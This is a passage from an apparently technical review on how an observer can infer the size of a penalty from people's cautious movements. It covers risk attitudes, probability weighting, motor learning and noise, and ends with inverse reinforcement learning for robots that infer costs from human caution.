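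Other people may misjudge or misuse the probabilities themselves. Prospect theory, a model of choice that allows for this, explains why the same person might buy both a lottery ticket and insurance: they give small probabilities too much weight. O'Brien and Ahmed (2015), in *Threat affects risk preferences in movement decision making*, use this formula for the weight a person gives to a probability P:

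weight = exp(−(−ln P)^γ)

When γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. When γ is 0.82, a chance of 1 in 1,000 counts as about 1 in 130, and when γ is 1.2, it counts as about 1 in 26,000.

The table shows what an observer who ignored these attitudes would infer on the 18 mm strip with a σ of 4 mm. The probability rows assume the person weights the chances of the reward and the penalty separately.

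| Person's attitude | Inferred L when the true L is 5 | Inferred L when the true L is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Counts losses double (λ = 2) | 10 | 200 |
| Dislikes variance (θ = 0.1) | 8 | about 1,100 |
| Likes variance (θ = −0.1) | 1.7 | none: the person would seek the penalty |
| Overweights small probabilities (γ = 0.82) | 11 | about 1,700 |
| Underweights small probabilities (γ = 1.2) | 2 | 16 |

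Loss aversion multiplies the inferred penalty by the same factor whatever its size, while the other attitudes distort large penalties much more than small ones. The missing entry shows a flaw in the variance formula. Under it, a person with a θ of −0.1 would value the spread of outcomes so highly that they would choose an aim point that incurs a penalty of 100 times the reward about half the time. Nobody behaves like that, so a θ estimated from small penalties can't describe a risk-seeking person's response to large ones.

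Attitudes to losses and to probabilities can also cancel out. Someone who weights losses twice as heavily as gains but underweights small probabilities may aim close to the optimal point, so an observer would see no sign of either bias.

### Aiming too close to the edge

In the early touch-screen experiments, the best aim point always lay on a line of symmetry, so people had to search in only one direction. Wu and colleagues removed this symmetry in 2004 by placing regions with different penalties, such as 10 and 50 points, around a 40-point target. They noted that people's errors may have leaned toward the larger penalty. *Sub-optimality in motor planning is retained throughout 9 days practice of 2250 trials* (Ota, Shinya and Kudo, 2016) describes a 2006 follow-up in which the same people aimed optimally when the layout was symmetric and the best point lay inside the target, but not when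 the layout was asymmetric and the best point lay inside a penalty region.

In *Does risk-sensitivity transfer across movements?*, O'Brien and Ahmed (2013) had people move a cursor towards the edge of a virtual cliff, either by reaching or by leaning with the whole body. People earned more points the closer they stopped to the edge, but were penalised for going over it. The researchers varied the penalty and added noise to the cursor, but in every condition people stopped closer to the edge than someone maximising their average score would.

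A similar formula to the strip's applies to a task like this. Suppose the score rises by k points per millimetre up to a line and drops by D points beyond it. Moving the aim a little closer gains k per millimetre on every movement that stays short of the line and loses D on every movement that it pushes across. If the person aims z standard deviations short of the line, the drop that would make this aim optimal is:

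D = kσ × Φ(z) / φ(z)

where φ is the height of the bell curve. Take a score that rises by a point every 3 mm, a drop of 100 points and a σ of 15 mm. The best aim is 31 mm short of the line. An observer would infer a drop of only about 41 points from someone who aimed 7 mm too close, and about 24 points from someone who aimed 12 mm too close.

Such errors can persist despite extensive practice. Ota and colleagues asked 15 people to press a button as close as possible to 2.3 seconds after a signal without going over. Presses closer to the deadline earned more, up to 100 points, while late presses earned nothing and set off an unpleasant alarm. After nine days and 2,250 trials, people's timing had become more consistent and their scores had risen, but ten of the 15 still chose a suboptimal time. One person kept aiming for almost the same time however variable their presses were. When a late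 press earned as much as an equally early one, the group's average was statistically indistinguishable from the optimum, so the errors came from the asymmetric payoff.

Individuals erred in different directions. The researchers fitted each person's timing with a power function, in which a score of x has a subjective value of x^α. An α above 1 means that subjective value rises faster than the score, which leads a person to aim closer to the deadline. Eleven of the 15 people had an α above 1 on the first day, and seven did on the last. A correction based on the group's average would therefore have made the estimates worse for many of its members.

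Nor does it help to show people their own scatter, as Ota and colleagues found in the display experiment described earlier.

Children err more consistently than adults. *Risky visuomotor choices during rapid reaching in childhood* compared 48 children aged 6 to 11 with 15 adults on the overlapping circles. A hit was worth 1 point and the penalty was 1 or 5. The children took too much risk and lost points, while the adults came close to the optimum. To find out why, the researchers tested whether the children understood the points, asking, for example, whether they would rather lose 5 points once or 1 point four times. They also asked how many touches out of ten would hit circles of various sizes. Distorted values and probabilities did not explain the children's errors, so the researchers suggest that children may pursue a different goal, or may not yet be able to combine values with probabilities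 while planning a movement. An observer who assumed that the children aimed optimally would conclude that they minded the penalty less than adults did.

Competing against an opponent can undo people's tendency to aim too close to a penalty within a few movements. *Optimizing motor decision-making through competition with opponents* (Ota, Tanae and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments in which people reached toward a line beyond which the score fell to zero. Two groups, playing alone, aimed an average of 7 and 12 mm too close to the line. They pulled back by 8 and 11 mm within the first five movements against a computer-controlled opponent. Pairs of human opponents also pulled back. By the end of the session, the eight people whose opponent played too cautiously were aiming almost exactly at the optimum on average, with a confidence interval extending 6 mm either way. The nine people whose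 opponent played optimally were still aiming 6 mm too close.

Each movement was scored the same way in both settings, but an observer who knew nothing about the opponent would have inferred that the drop had suddenly become more serious. Competition does change people's goal, though, because they have to beat a rival's total over ten movements, and the aim that wins most often can differ from the aim with the best average. *Competition Rather Than Observation and Cooperation Facilitates Optimal Motor Planning* repeated the comparison with partners whom people cooperated with or watched, and reports a significant change only for people competing with a cautious opponent. With six people in each group, the study could easily have missed smaller effects of the other arrangements.

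### Why people take more or less risk

Researchers who use these tasks call people risk-seeking if they aim too close to the edge. The label describes only where a person aims, because someone who underestimates their own σ will also aim too close, even if they don't like risk.

Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert designed a task that detects a real attitude to variance more directly. In *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Feedback Control Accounts for Sensorimotor Behavior under Uncertainty* (2010), six people steered a randomly drifting virtual ball toward the centre of a line. They lost points for the square of the final error and for the square of their steering effort. With penalties of this form, the steering rule that minimises the average loss is the same however strongly the ball drifts, so someone who cares only about the average should correct a given deviation equally hard under strong and weak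 drift. Five of the six corrected significantly harder under strong drift when the penalty for effort was small, and four did when it was large, as people who dislike variance would.

The same researchers found mostly the opposite attitude in their 2011 experiment. People chose between a fixed effort, holding the hand against a spring 10 cm from the start, and a gamble on a lighter or heavier effort. Nagengast and colleagues adjusted the gamble until each of 14 people took it half the time. Nine were risk-seeking, two were risk-averse and three could not be distinguished from risk-neutral. For a gamble with a variance of 5 cm², the fitted values imply that the most risk-seeking person would have accepted an average distance of up to 12.3 cm, and the most risk-averse only up to 9 cm. The two experiments tested different people, but their results give little support for applying the same correction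 to everyone.

In *Economic decision-making compared with an equivalent motor task* (2009), Wu, Delgado and Maloney compared the same people's choices in ordinary lotteries, with stated probabilities, and in equivalent movement lotteries, where the chance of winning depended on hitting a target. People took more risk in the movement lotteries. They overweighted small probabilities in the ordinary lotteries and underweighted them in the movement ones, but the value they placed on the money did not differ systematically between the two.

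Because of this reversal, asking people about money gambles, the easiest way to measure their risk attitude, can mislead. Suppose a person's γ is 0.82 on paper and 1.2 when they move. On the strip, their aim would suggest an L of 16 when the true value was 100. An observer who trusted the paper test would think the person had exaggerated the danger and would lower the estimate further.

Some of these distortions could come from people's beliefs about their own noise, because a person in a movement lottery has to judge their own chance of hitting. In O'Brien and Ahmed's 2015 experiment, 20 people chose between targets with different widths and cash prizes, for both reaching and leaning movements. At ground level, they picked the riskier target 56% of the time for reaching and 62% for leaning. O'Brien and Ahmed suspected that people underestimated how variable their leaning was. But adding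 a factor for misjudged σ did not improve their model's fit to the choices, and the estimated factor did not differ significantly from 1.

The target-choice task from the previous section separates believed noise from distorted probabilities more cleanly. As Zhang and colleagues point out, both targets carry the same prize, so a person who distorts probabilities but keeps them in the right order will still choose the target they think is easier to hit. An experimenter can first measure believed noise from these choices, then look for distorted probabilities in choices with unequal prizes.

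### Correcting the estimate with known penalties

Comparing a person's shift for an unknown penalty with their shift for a known one removes any error that multiplies all shifts by the same amount, such as a mistaken belief about σ. It doesn't remove the error from loss aversion, which changes different shifts by different factors. Suppose a person counts losses double, and an observer calibrates with an L of 5 before estimating an L that is really 100. The shifts are 2.1 mm and 4.7 mm. Putting their ratio into the calibration formula gives an L of about 52, roughly half the true value, whereas the ordinary strip formula would have given 200, twice the true value.

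If the observer knows that the person's belief about their own noise is correct, one known penalty is enough to correct the estimate. The known penalty of 5 looks like 10, so λ is 2, and the estimate of 200 should be halved to 100. If that belief may also be wrong, the observer needs at least two known penalties. For someone who weighs gains and losses equally, the shift for an L of 100 is 2.6 times the shift for an L of 5, whatever they believe about σ. For someone who counts losses double, it is only 2.2 times as large. Telling these two people apart reliably would take roughly 700 movements at each penalty, and even then the observer couldn't tell from the ratio whether loss aversion or some other attitude had changed it.

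A more robust method is to try a range of announced penalties until one produces the same aim as the unknown penalty. If a person shifts their aim by 4.7 mm for both the unknown penalty and an announced L of 100, the observer can estimate the unknown L at 100 without deciding how much of the shift came from loss aversion, a dislike of variance, distorted probabilities or a mistaken σ. The target, the noise and the person's way of deciding have to be the same in both conditions. The range also has to include a penalty as bad as the unknown one. An experimenter can arrange that with points, but can't announce and inflict a real injury. For severe penalties, the observer has to measure the bias with small ones and extrapolate.

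### Does a person's risk attitude carry over?

Within one task, people are fairly consistent. In the nine-day timing experiment, if one person aimed 100 ms closer to the deadline than another on the first day, relative to each person's optimal time, they typically aimed 70 ms closer on the last. The first day's errors accounted for about two thirds of the variation in the last day's. Ota and colleagues found similar consistency in reaching between sessions a few days apart, with slopes of 0.76 for people who had seen no display of their scatter and 0.63 for those who had. In the drifting-ball task, Nagengast and colleagues estimated each person's risk attitude separately for low and high steering penalties, and the two estimates agreed for five of the six people.

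That is enough for calibration to improve the estimate, but not to make it exact. Suppose a person shifts 0.68 times as far as they should during calibration, and 30% of that error has gone by the time they face the unknown penalty, so they now shift 0.78 times as far as they should. If the true L is 100, an observer who made no correction would infer about 35, and one who applied the correction from calibration would infer about 190.

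People's risk-taking is less consistent when the movement changes. In the cliff task, people who took too much risk when reaching also did so when leaning, but *Does risk-sensitivity transfer across movements?* reports that the degree did not carry over. An observer who calibrated on arm movements would therefore know which way to correct an estimate for a leaning movement, but not by how much.

It may also fail when the danger changes. O'Brien and Ahmed's participants chose their targets once at ground level and again at the edge of a platform 0.8 m high, wearing a slack safety harness. For leaning, the median γ fell from 0.99 to 0.82, so people gave small probabilities more weight when they could fall. The evidence is weak (p = 0.049), and individuals changed in different directions. People whose choices became more cautious for reaching did not reliably become more cautious for leaning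 (the correlation between the two changes was 0.29). If the decrease in γ were real and applied to the strip, an observer who had calibrated on the ground would infer an L of around 1,700 on the platform when the true value was 100.

Even infants respond to the kind of danger they face. *Risky visuomotor choices during rapid reaching in childhood* describes earlier work in which 17-month-olds tried to squeeze through impossibly small openings when the worst outcome was getting stuck, but were overly cautious when they could fall off a table.

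Economists have found that attitudes to risk also shift with the stakes and probabilities. *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2022) asked people what they would pay for lotteries and found that their risk attitudes changed systematically with the size of the prize or loss, even at the same probability. *On the Source and Instability of Probability Weighting* (Frydman and Jin, 2023) found that people responded more sharply to probabilities of the kind they had come to expect. On the 18 mm strip, a person aiming optimally hits the penalty about once in 250 movements when L is 5 and once in 115,000 when L is 10,000, so practice with the first risk may be a very poor guide to how someone weighs the second.

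The task can also affect how much bias an observer can detect. Jarvstad and colleagues showed that altering a target's size and distance can make the same person appear optimal or suboptimal. People may express caution through something other than their aim. In *Keeping Safe*, people's movements past a glass took about 15 milliseconds longer if it was fragile than if it was sturdy, but followed the same path. An observer who relied only on hand position would have concluded that people didn't care which glass they broke.

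### Preferences and mistakes

A deeper objection applies even to a person whose attitude to risk never changes. Armstrong and Mindermann, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), describe an agent as a reward function, which specifies what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. They prove that behaviour alone cannot determine both. Any behaviour fits a perfect planner with a reward function that favours exactly what the agent does, a planner that always chooses the worst action under the opposite reward function, or a planner that ignores reward altogether. Watching the agent in more situations doesn't help, because all three explanations predict the same behaviour everywhere.

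Armstrong and Mindermann show that an observer can't rule out the absurd explanations by preferring the simplest one, as scientists often do when several explanations fit equally well. The absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation of the behaviour can be, and a true account of a person's wants and biases is probably more complicated. The observer has to assume something about what people want or what counts as a mistake, and that assumption can't come from the behaviour itself.

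Someone who counts losses double may really mind losing points twice as much, or may be mistaken about what the points are worth to them. Common sense rules out the explanation that a person reaching for a green circle is trying to lose points and failing, but it doesn't settle which of these two is right, because both are believable.

Experimenters have a better reply when they announce the payoffs. If they assume that people understand the points and want as much money as possible, they can attribute any departure from the best aim to the planner and measure it. This accepts Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion and supplies the assumption they call for, which is safe when points convert to money. The observer must also assume that the planner works the same way for the unknown penalty. The evidence on changes of movement and danger makes that assumption much less safe.

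Hahn, Wang and Wei's proof that researchers can usually recover a person's loss function is also consistent with the argument, because it assumes that the person responds in the best way for their beliefs and losses. This assumption fixes the planner in advance, which makes the loss function recoverable.

Whether an observer should remove loss aversion from the estimate depends on what the estimate is for. In a session of several hundred movements, a participant takes home the total, and losing a point reduces it by exactly as much as winning a point increases it. Counting losses double looks like a mistake in that setting, but it reduces winnings by only 0.3% on the 18 mm strip with an L of 5, so the person has little reason to notice or correct it.

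An experimenter can test whether the person is responding only to the word "loss" by adding a bonus of 500 points to every movement. Hitting the target then scores 600, missing everything scores 500 and hitting the penalty scores 0. The differences between the outcomes are the same as before, so someone who cares about the total should aim at the same point. Someone who counts losses double no longer faces any losses, so their shift should shrink from 2.1 mm to 1.6 mm. Detecting that change would take about 440 movements under each description. If the aim does change, the person would probably agree that the extra weight was a mistake after seeing the two descriptions side by side.

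An injury differs from lost points because later success doesn't make up for it. Someone who gives an injury more weight than a long-run average would suggest may be allowing for pain, dread or being unable to try again, which are all part of the penalty for them. If an observer removed the extra weight, the person would reject the resulting estimate. The same applies to a dislike of variance when one bad outcome could ruin the person.

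There is less reason to preserve distorted probabilities. A person who treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident as 1 in 26,000 is acting as if the accident were rarer than it is. They don't want it to matter less, but an observer who doesn't correct for this error will infer a smaller penalty than the one they fear.

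## Observing people who are still learning

The calculations so far treat a person's aim as fixed. Someone new to a task may still be adjusting their aim, in which case their average endpoint over a session mixes their early and later aims. These adjustments also add to the scatter of the endpoints, so learning can distort the estimate of σ.

### Aims that start too close to the penalty

Beginners should aim well away from a penalty because their movements scatter widely, then aim closer as they become more consistent. The conference abstract *Mo' money mo' problems* reports the opposite. People made 300 movements toward a target worth 100 points, which partly overlapped a region with a 500-point penalty. Their average endpoint moved away from the penalty with practice, even though their scatter was shrinking. The abstract suggests that people may have to hit the penalty region before they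 adopt a better aim.

If that is right, learning slows as people's aim improves, because they hit the penalty less often. On the 18 mm strip with a σ of 4 mm, someone aiming at the centre hits the penalty about once in 82 movements, but someone using the best aim for an L of 100 hits it only about once in 1,900. A person who learned only from penalties would therefore get very little evidence near that aim. People have to base their aim on what they already believe when nobody present has experienced the accident.

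Early movements can therefore make the penalty look too small. Suppose L is 100, and a person starts at the centre of the strip and closes 2% of the remaining distance to the best aim with each movement. Over 300 movements, their average shift is 3.4 mm instead of 4.1 mm. An observer who knew σ exactly would infer an L of 46. An observer who estimated σ from the same endpoints would infer 37, because the change in aim has widened the scatter.

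It's hard to say in general when an aim has settled. In a pilot experiment for *Human decision making anticipates future performance in motor learning*, nine people made 400 throws each at a small target, and their errors levelled off within 200 throws. People in the 2005 study of altered fingertip feedback adjusted their aim in fewer than 120 trials. A settled aim isn't necessarily a good one. *Sub-optimality in motor planning is retained throughout 9 days practice* found errors that remained after 2,250 trials.

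### Learning how large the noise is

People may also still be learning how variable their movements are. *Dynamic estimation of task-relevant variance in movement under risk* (2012) studied a task in which the best strategy depended on how uncertain recent outcomes had been. People aimed more cautiously when the uncertainty rose. Their estimate of uncertainty resembled an average of their recent squared errors, weighted toward the most recent.

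A simple rule of this kind is:

new variance estimate = (1 − a) × old estimate + a × (latest error)²

If a is 0.1, a value chosen here for illustration, and σ jumps from 4 mm to 6 mm, the true variance rises at once from 16 to 36 mm², but the person's estimate reaches only about 29 mm² after ten movements. If the true L is 100, an observer who used the new σ would infer an L of about 7 immediately after the jump and about 40 ten movements later.

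The rule also keeps the aim moving after the person has, in one sense, finished learning. With an a of 0.1 and constant noise, the variance estimate fluctuates by about a third of its value, because a few large errors in a row raise it and a few small ones lower it. For an L of 100, the aim would vary around 4.1 mm with a standard deviation of about 1.3 mm.

The experiment with drifting stripes shows that people can also stop learning early. The eight people whose hands followed the stripes in *Compensation for Changing Motor Uncertainty* learned how large their new scatter was, but never that it was wider than it was tall. Yet by the end of practice, each person's endpoints favoured the wider shape by odds of at least about 800 to 1. Someone who updated their beliefs correctly would have kept treating the scatter as round through practice and the test only if they had begun with odds of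 about 10²⁰ to 1 in favour of round scatter. A steady aim is therefore poor evidence that someone has learned everything relevant about their noise.

Learners may even act on a σ they have not yet reached. *Human decision making anticipates future performance in motor learning* found that people took their future accuracy into account when choosing among six targets, where smaller targets were worth more points. It isn't clear that people do the same when they choose an aim point. If they did, and someone with a σ of 5 mm aimed as if it were already 4 mm, an observer using the 5 mm σ would infer an L of 18 when it was really 100.

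People may find it harder to adjust to changes in the penalty than to changes in noise. *Participants are better at maximizing expected gain in a manual aiming task*, another conference abstract, reports that people do better when the probabilities change rapidly than when the payoffs do. Most experiments keep the payoffs the same for a whole block of movements, which gives people time to adjust. When someone handles a fragile object and then a sturdy one, an observer may see an aim that has not yet adjusted to either.

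### When a wandering aim looks like noise

Suppose a person's σ is 4 mm but their aim wanders from movement to movement with a standard deviation of 2 mm. If the wandering is unrelated to the noise in each movement, the variances add:

measured σ = √(4² + 2²) = 4.5 mm

The average endpoint may still be in exactly the right place. For a penalty ratio of 1,000 on the 18 mm strip, that is 6.1 mm from the centre. But an observer who believes that σ is 4.5 mm expects a larger shift for such a severe penalty, and so concludes that the penalty must be smaller. By the error law, the inferred 1 + L is the true value raised to the power 16/20:

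1,001^0.8 ≈ 250

The table gives the inferred L for three amounts of wandering, with σ still at 4 mm.

| Standard deviation of the aim | True L = 5 | True L = 100 | True L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 4.4 | 76 | about 670 |
| 2 mm | 3.2 | 39 | about 250 |
| 3 mm | 2.1 | 18 | about 80 |

Recording more movements doesn't reduce these errors.

All of this assumes that the person hedges only against the 4 mm. Whether they should depends on why the aim wanders. According to van Beers (2009), motor noise arises partly while the brain plans a movement and partly while the body carries it out. A darts player who means to aim at the same spot each time may therefore still plan slightly different throws. The player can't choose to remove that variation, and someone who knows about it should hedge against the total of 4.5 mm. An observer who removed the wandering and used 4 mm would then make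 the opposite mistake, and estimate L as about 5,600 when it is really 1,000.

The observer should, however, leave deliberate changes of aim out of σ, because a person who tries the left of the target for a while and then the right is no less precise at either place. The observer often can't tell from endpoints alone whether the changes were deliberate.

### Six kinds of feedback

Wolf and colleagues faced this problem in their 2026 study of eye movements, and they chose not to settle on one value of σ. Their participants looked at a bar about 9.5 cm wide. The reward on one half and the penalty on the other both grew toward the middle, where the penalty was twice the reward. The best place to look was therefore a little way into the reward half, and further in for people with more scatter.

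Wolf and colleagues divided the participants into six groups of 20. Each participant made 300 eye movements with accurate feedback and then 300 with noise added to the feedback. Three groups saw where their eyes had landed, and the other three saw their score. Within each set of three, one group got feedback on each movement right after making it, one got a summary of the last 30 movements after every 30 movements, and one got a summary of the last 30 after every movement. The summaries gave the average, the extremes and the range covering the middle half of the results.

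The researchers set an upper limit on each person's motor noise by measuring the spread of endpoints around that person's overall average, which counts every change of aim as noise. They set a lower limit by measuring the spread around a moving average so narrow that it followed almost every movement, which counts most of the variation as changes of aim. They then calculated the best aim for each limit and called the range between these two aims the region of optimality. They judged an aim clearly too risky or too cautious only if it fell outside this region.

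With accurate feedback, the region ran on average from 0.69 to 1.10 degrees of visual angle from the middle of the bar. (A degree was about 1.2 cm on the screen.) Participants looked 0.84 degrees from the middle on average, which is inside the region. But individual averages had a standard deviation of 0.56 degrees. If they followed a bell curve, only about 28% would fall between those two limits. As in the touch-screen experiments, a group's average can look optimal even when most of its members' averages do not.

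People who saw their score after every movement did best, outscoring those who saw each endpoint by about one standard deviation, both before and after the researchers added noise. Among people who got summaries, performance did not differ reliably between those shown scores and those shown endpoints. The frequency of feedback alone can't explain the advantage, because people who got a summary of their scores after every movement also did worse. Wolf and colleagues suggest that a score tells people directly whether a movement succeeded, whereas people who saw an endpoint near the middle of the bar had to judge which half it was in. A visible line down the middle might have helped them.

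The best group was the most consistent, which makes it the most useful for an observer, but its members took too much risk. With accurate feedback, 47% of their movements landed between the middle of the bar and the region of optimality, and 23% landed beyond the region. Wolf and colleagues calculated where the region would have been if the largest penalty had only equalled the largest reward, and this group's aims fitted that region better than the actual one. An observer who assumed optimal aiming would probably have inferred too small a penalty even from the people with the best feedback.

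In the second half of the experiment, the added noise should have shifted people's aim by 0.24 degrees, judging by the lower limit, or 0.28 degrees, judging by the upper one. Their aim shifted by 0.09 degrees, about a third of the required shift, though Wolf and colleagues put it at about a quarter in their discussion.

One reason may be that participants did not see the larger errors as their own, since they had been told that a different algorithm would now work out where they had looked. The payment rule also gave them little reason to adjust. Wolf and colleagues paid people for their true score or their altered one, whichever was higher, so anyone who knew the rule could safely have kept the old aim.

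The method of adding known noise to infer L assumes that people adjust fully to the noise, so partial adjustment is a serious problem for it. In the earlier example, where L is 100, the added noise should increase the shift by 5.2 mm. If people made only a third of that adjustment, the observer would infer an L of 3.7, and if they made only a quarter, an L of 2.2. The drifting stripes, which disturbed the hand itself, produced shifts of about the right overall size. So did the altered fingertip display in 2005, which means people don't always discount noise in their feedback. An observer would first have to use a known penalty to check whether people adjust fully to the added noise.

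### Allowing for learning

Discarding the early movements is the simplest remedy. In the example of the person who closes 2% of the gap each time, leaving out the first 100 of 300 movements raises the inferred L from 46 to 86, closer to the true value of 100. With σ known, it also widens the 95% interval for 1 + L from a factor of 1.7 in each direction to a factor of 1.9. The observer has to decide how many movements to discard, and someone who learns more slowly will still be learning after that point. When the hazard is real, the observer may have only the early movements.

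A moving average keeps all the data and follows the aim as it changes, but a narrow window removes some of the real noise because each endpoint pulls the average toward itself. For their lower limit, Wolf and colleagues used a bell-shaped window with a standard deviation of one movement. For a person with a perfectly steady aim and independent errors, that window would leave only 70% of the true σ. An observer who used the result would infer an L of 39 when the true value was 5, and about 14,000 when it was 100. This does no harm when the goal is to avoid calling people suboptimal without good evidence, but it makes the lower limit almost useless for inferring a severe penalty.

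Widening the window to a standard deviation of 5 movements reduces the underestimate of σ to about 5%, and widening it to 20 reduces it to about 1%. But a wide window smooths over quick changes of aim, so the observer counts them as noise. If errors are independent, the observer can correct for the underestimate, which then depends only on the shape of the window, but has no such correction for the missed changes of aim.

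Before choosing a window, the observer can test whether the aim is wandering. Successive endpoints are uncorrelated if the aim is steady, but tend to fall on the same side of the average if it wanders slowly. With a σ of 4 mm and slow wandering of 2 mm, the correlation between neighbouring endpoints is 2²/(4² + 2²), or 0.2. Reliably detecting a correlation that small takes about 200 movements. With 40 movements, a standard test would miss it about three times in four.

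Movements made after a penalty provide a second test. A movement that hits the penalty is usually unlucky, so if the person's aim is steady, the next endpoint should on average be back in the usual place. This happened in Wolf and colleagues' experiment when people got feedback on each movement. In the groups that saw a summary every 30 movements, the endpoint after a penalty was still 0.34 degrees closer to the penalty side than the person's average, and later endpoints moved back by only about 0.03 degrees per movement. Wolf and colleagues think these people may have gradually lost track of where they meant to look. If so, some of their penalties would have come from a drifting aim, not from a single bad movement.

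A person's aim can keep moving even when their data pass these tests. In van Beers's account, people adjust their aim after each error by the amount that minimises their scatter. Neighbouring endpoints should then be uncorrelated, because any remaining correlation would mean that a slightly larger or smaller correction could reduce the scatter further. The person can't avoid this movement of the aim, so the total scatter is the right σ to use.

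The most ambitious remedy is to model the learning. Cheng and Sabes (2007), in *Calibration of visually guided reaching is driven by error-corrective learning*, shifted people's visual feedback by a random amount that varied over time, and fitted their reaches with a model in which a hidden state changes from one reach to the next. The model reproduced both the changes in the average endpoint and the correlations between the errors and the shifts. They were studying how people correct errors, not how they respond to penalties, but a similar model could describe an aim moving away from a penalty:

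next aim = current aim + b × (final aim − current aim) + planning noise

endpoint = current aim + execution noise

Here b is the fraction of the remaining gap that the person closes with each movement. The observer estimates b, the final aim and the two kinds of noise together, then puts the final aim into the strip formula.

In the running example, if planning noise is negligible and the observer knows σ and b (0.02), using all 300 movements would give an estimate of 1 + L to within a factor of 1.8. This is slightly more precise than discarding the first 100, and it removes the bias. If the observer also has to estimate b, the factor rises to about 2.3.

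The model is least helpful when only the start of learning has been observed. Someone who closes 2% of the gap to the best aim for an L of 100 on each movement initially shifts by about 0.08 mm per movement, as does someone who closes 5% of the gap to the best aim for an L of 5. Their aims diverge only when the second person's begins to level off. After 50 movements, with b unknown, the standard error of the estimated final aim would be more than 11 mm, which is over half the width of the strip.

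Even with a good estimate of the final aim, an observer can infer the penalty correctly only if the person's aim is approaching the best aim point. Someone like the participants who still aimed too close to the deadline after nine days would follow a smooth learning curve that levels off at the wrong aim point. The observer could fit that curve perfectly and still infer too small a penalty.

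## Robot learners that infer costs from human caution

The distance a robot should keep from a danger depends on its own motor noise, so copying the distance a careful person keeps can leave it too close or too far away. On the 18 mm strip, when the penalty is five times the reward, a person with a σ of 4 mm should shift their aim by 1.6 mm. A robot with a σ of 1 mm needs to shift by only 0.1 mm, and one with a σ of 8 mm by 6.4 mm.

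If the reward is 100 points and the clumsier robot copies the person's 1.6 mm shift, it will hit the penalty region on about 9% of its movements and earn an average of 27 points. If it infers L and works out its own shift, it will hit the penalty region less than 3% of the time and average 46 points. The more precise robot loses nothing by copying on this strip, but it would do badly on a strip only 6 mm wide, where the person's best aim is outside the target, 4.8 mm from the centre. A robot with a σ of 1 mm that copied this aim would hit the target less than 4% of the time, whereas a shift of 0.3 mm would let it hit almost every time.

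A fairly rough estimate of L is good enough when the robot only has to choose an aim. If the clumsier robot took L to be 2.5 or 10 when it was really 5, it would lose only about 6% of its potential winnings, because expected gain changes little with aim near its peak. Errors in L matter more for other decisions. A robot deciding how much to spend on preventing an accident that it can't avoid by aiming elsewhere would spend about twice as much if its estimate were twice as high.

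### Many rewards for the same behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies rewards, and an algorithm looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that collects as much reward as possible over time. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards from the policy, but usually many different rewards would make the same policy the best one.

Suppose a walker can follow a cliff edge for five steps, with a 1% chance of slipping over at each step, or take a safe path that is two steps longer. If the walker takes the safe path, a fall must be worse for them than about 40 extra steps. It could even be worse than 40 million, because the walker would take the same path either way.

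Some methods get more information by assuming that people occasionally choose worse actions, and do so less often the worse those actions are:

probability of an action ∝ exp(β × Q)

Here Q is the total reward the person can expect after taking the action, and β sets how reliably they choose the best action. An observer can then estimate how much reward a mistake loses from how often the person makes it, but only if they make it at all. With a β of 1 and two possible actions, a person would pick an action that is 20 points worse about once in 500 million choices. An observer who watched a few thousand choices would see no such mistakes, whether the difference was 20 points or 20,000.

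### A cliff and a price for care

Hanslope and Aitchison let people show how much they feared a fall in a simulated grid world of four squares by six. A cliff runs along one edge, and the goal is at the end of the cliff. Reaching the goal earns a medium-sized reward, falling off the cliff brings a very large penalty, and either ends the run. Every move brings a small penalty.

Each move combines a direction with a level of care, c. The move goes in the chosen direction with probability 1 − 2^(−c), and otherwise in a random direction. Each extra level of care halves the chance of a random direction but adds a fixed amount to the move's cost.

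As a baseline, the researchers used an existing method that is guaranteed to recover the rewards from unlimited data. The baseline had no levels of care, and moves always went in the chosen direction. After 10,000 runs by a simulated agent, the method located the cliff and the goal but greatly underestimated the penalty for falling.

The researchers then calculated the best policy for a world with 14 levels of care. This policy was more careful near the cliff and often moved away from it. From 100 runs, their own method recovered the severity of the fall. It picked the rewards that made the policy optimal and gave each chosen action the largest possible margin over the next best action. Doubling every reward would double that margin, so they capped rewards at 1,000. The method can therefore recover the size of the penalty only relative to the other rewards.

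Finally, a person played the game with arrow keys, holding a key down longer to take more care. A bar on the screen showed the level of care and the penalty for it. People don't follow the best policy exactly, so the researchers switched to a method that allows for mistakes. It searches for rewards under which the player's usual moves are rarely worse than the alternatives. Ten runs were enough to show that the fall carried a severe penalty, although the estimated rewards varied considerably.

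A single move shows why care is so informative. Suppose a slip costs D, and each level of care costs 1. The expected cost of the move is:

expected cost = c + D × 2^(−c)

Going from level c − 1 to level c saves D × 2^(−c) on average, so it is worthwhile only if D is at least 2^c. Stopping at level c makes sense only if D is at most 2^(c+1). Each further level of care therefore doubles the cost an observer would infer.

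| Level of care chosen | Chance of a slip | Implied cost of a slip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 to 4 |
| 5 | 3% | 32 to 64 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1,024 to 2,048 |
| 14 (the maximum) | 0.006% | 16,384 or more |

In the grid, only some slips lead over the cliff. If one in four does, a fall must be about four times as bad as the table suggests. At the highest level, the observer can infer only a minimum, as with the walker.

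The flat peak also remains a problem. If D is 1,500, the best level is 10, but choosing level 12 raises the average loss by only 8%. From that choice, the observer would infer a cost about four times too high.

The baseline differed in its learning method and its lack of slips as well as in the absence of care, so comparing the numbers of runs does not isolate the effect of care. The conditions of the human test were also very favourable. The player was one of the researchers and knew the best policy well. The player entered the level of care explicitly, so nobody had to estimate it from a movement, and the learner knew that each level halved the chance of a slip. A player who thought that each level cut the chance by only a third would choose level 10 for a D of between 115 and 173, and an observer who assumed the true halving would infer a D about ten times as large.

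Hanslope and Aitchison suggest using the speed of people's movements as a sign of care. The speed–accuracy curve that Dean and colleagues fitted to reaching movements gives this some support. If a person's hit rate can eventually reach 100%, the curve predicts that their misses halve with each fixed increase in movement time. With a time constant (τ) of 150 milliseconds, that increase is 104 milliseconds, which would act like one more level of care. But many people still miss occasionally however slowly they move, and once their hit rate levels off, extra time is weak evidence of how much they fear a miss.

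### Why uncertain decisions reveal more

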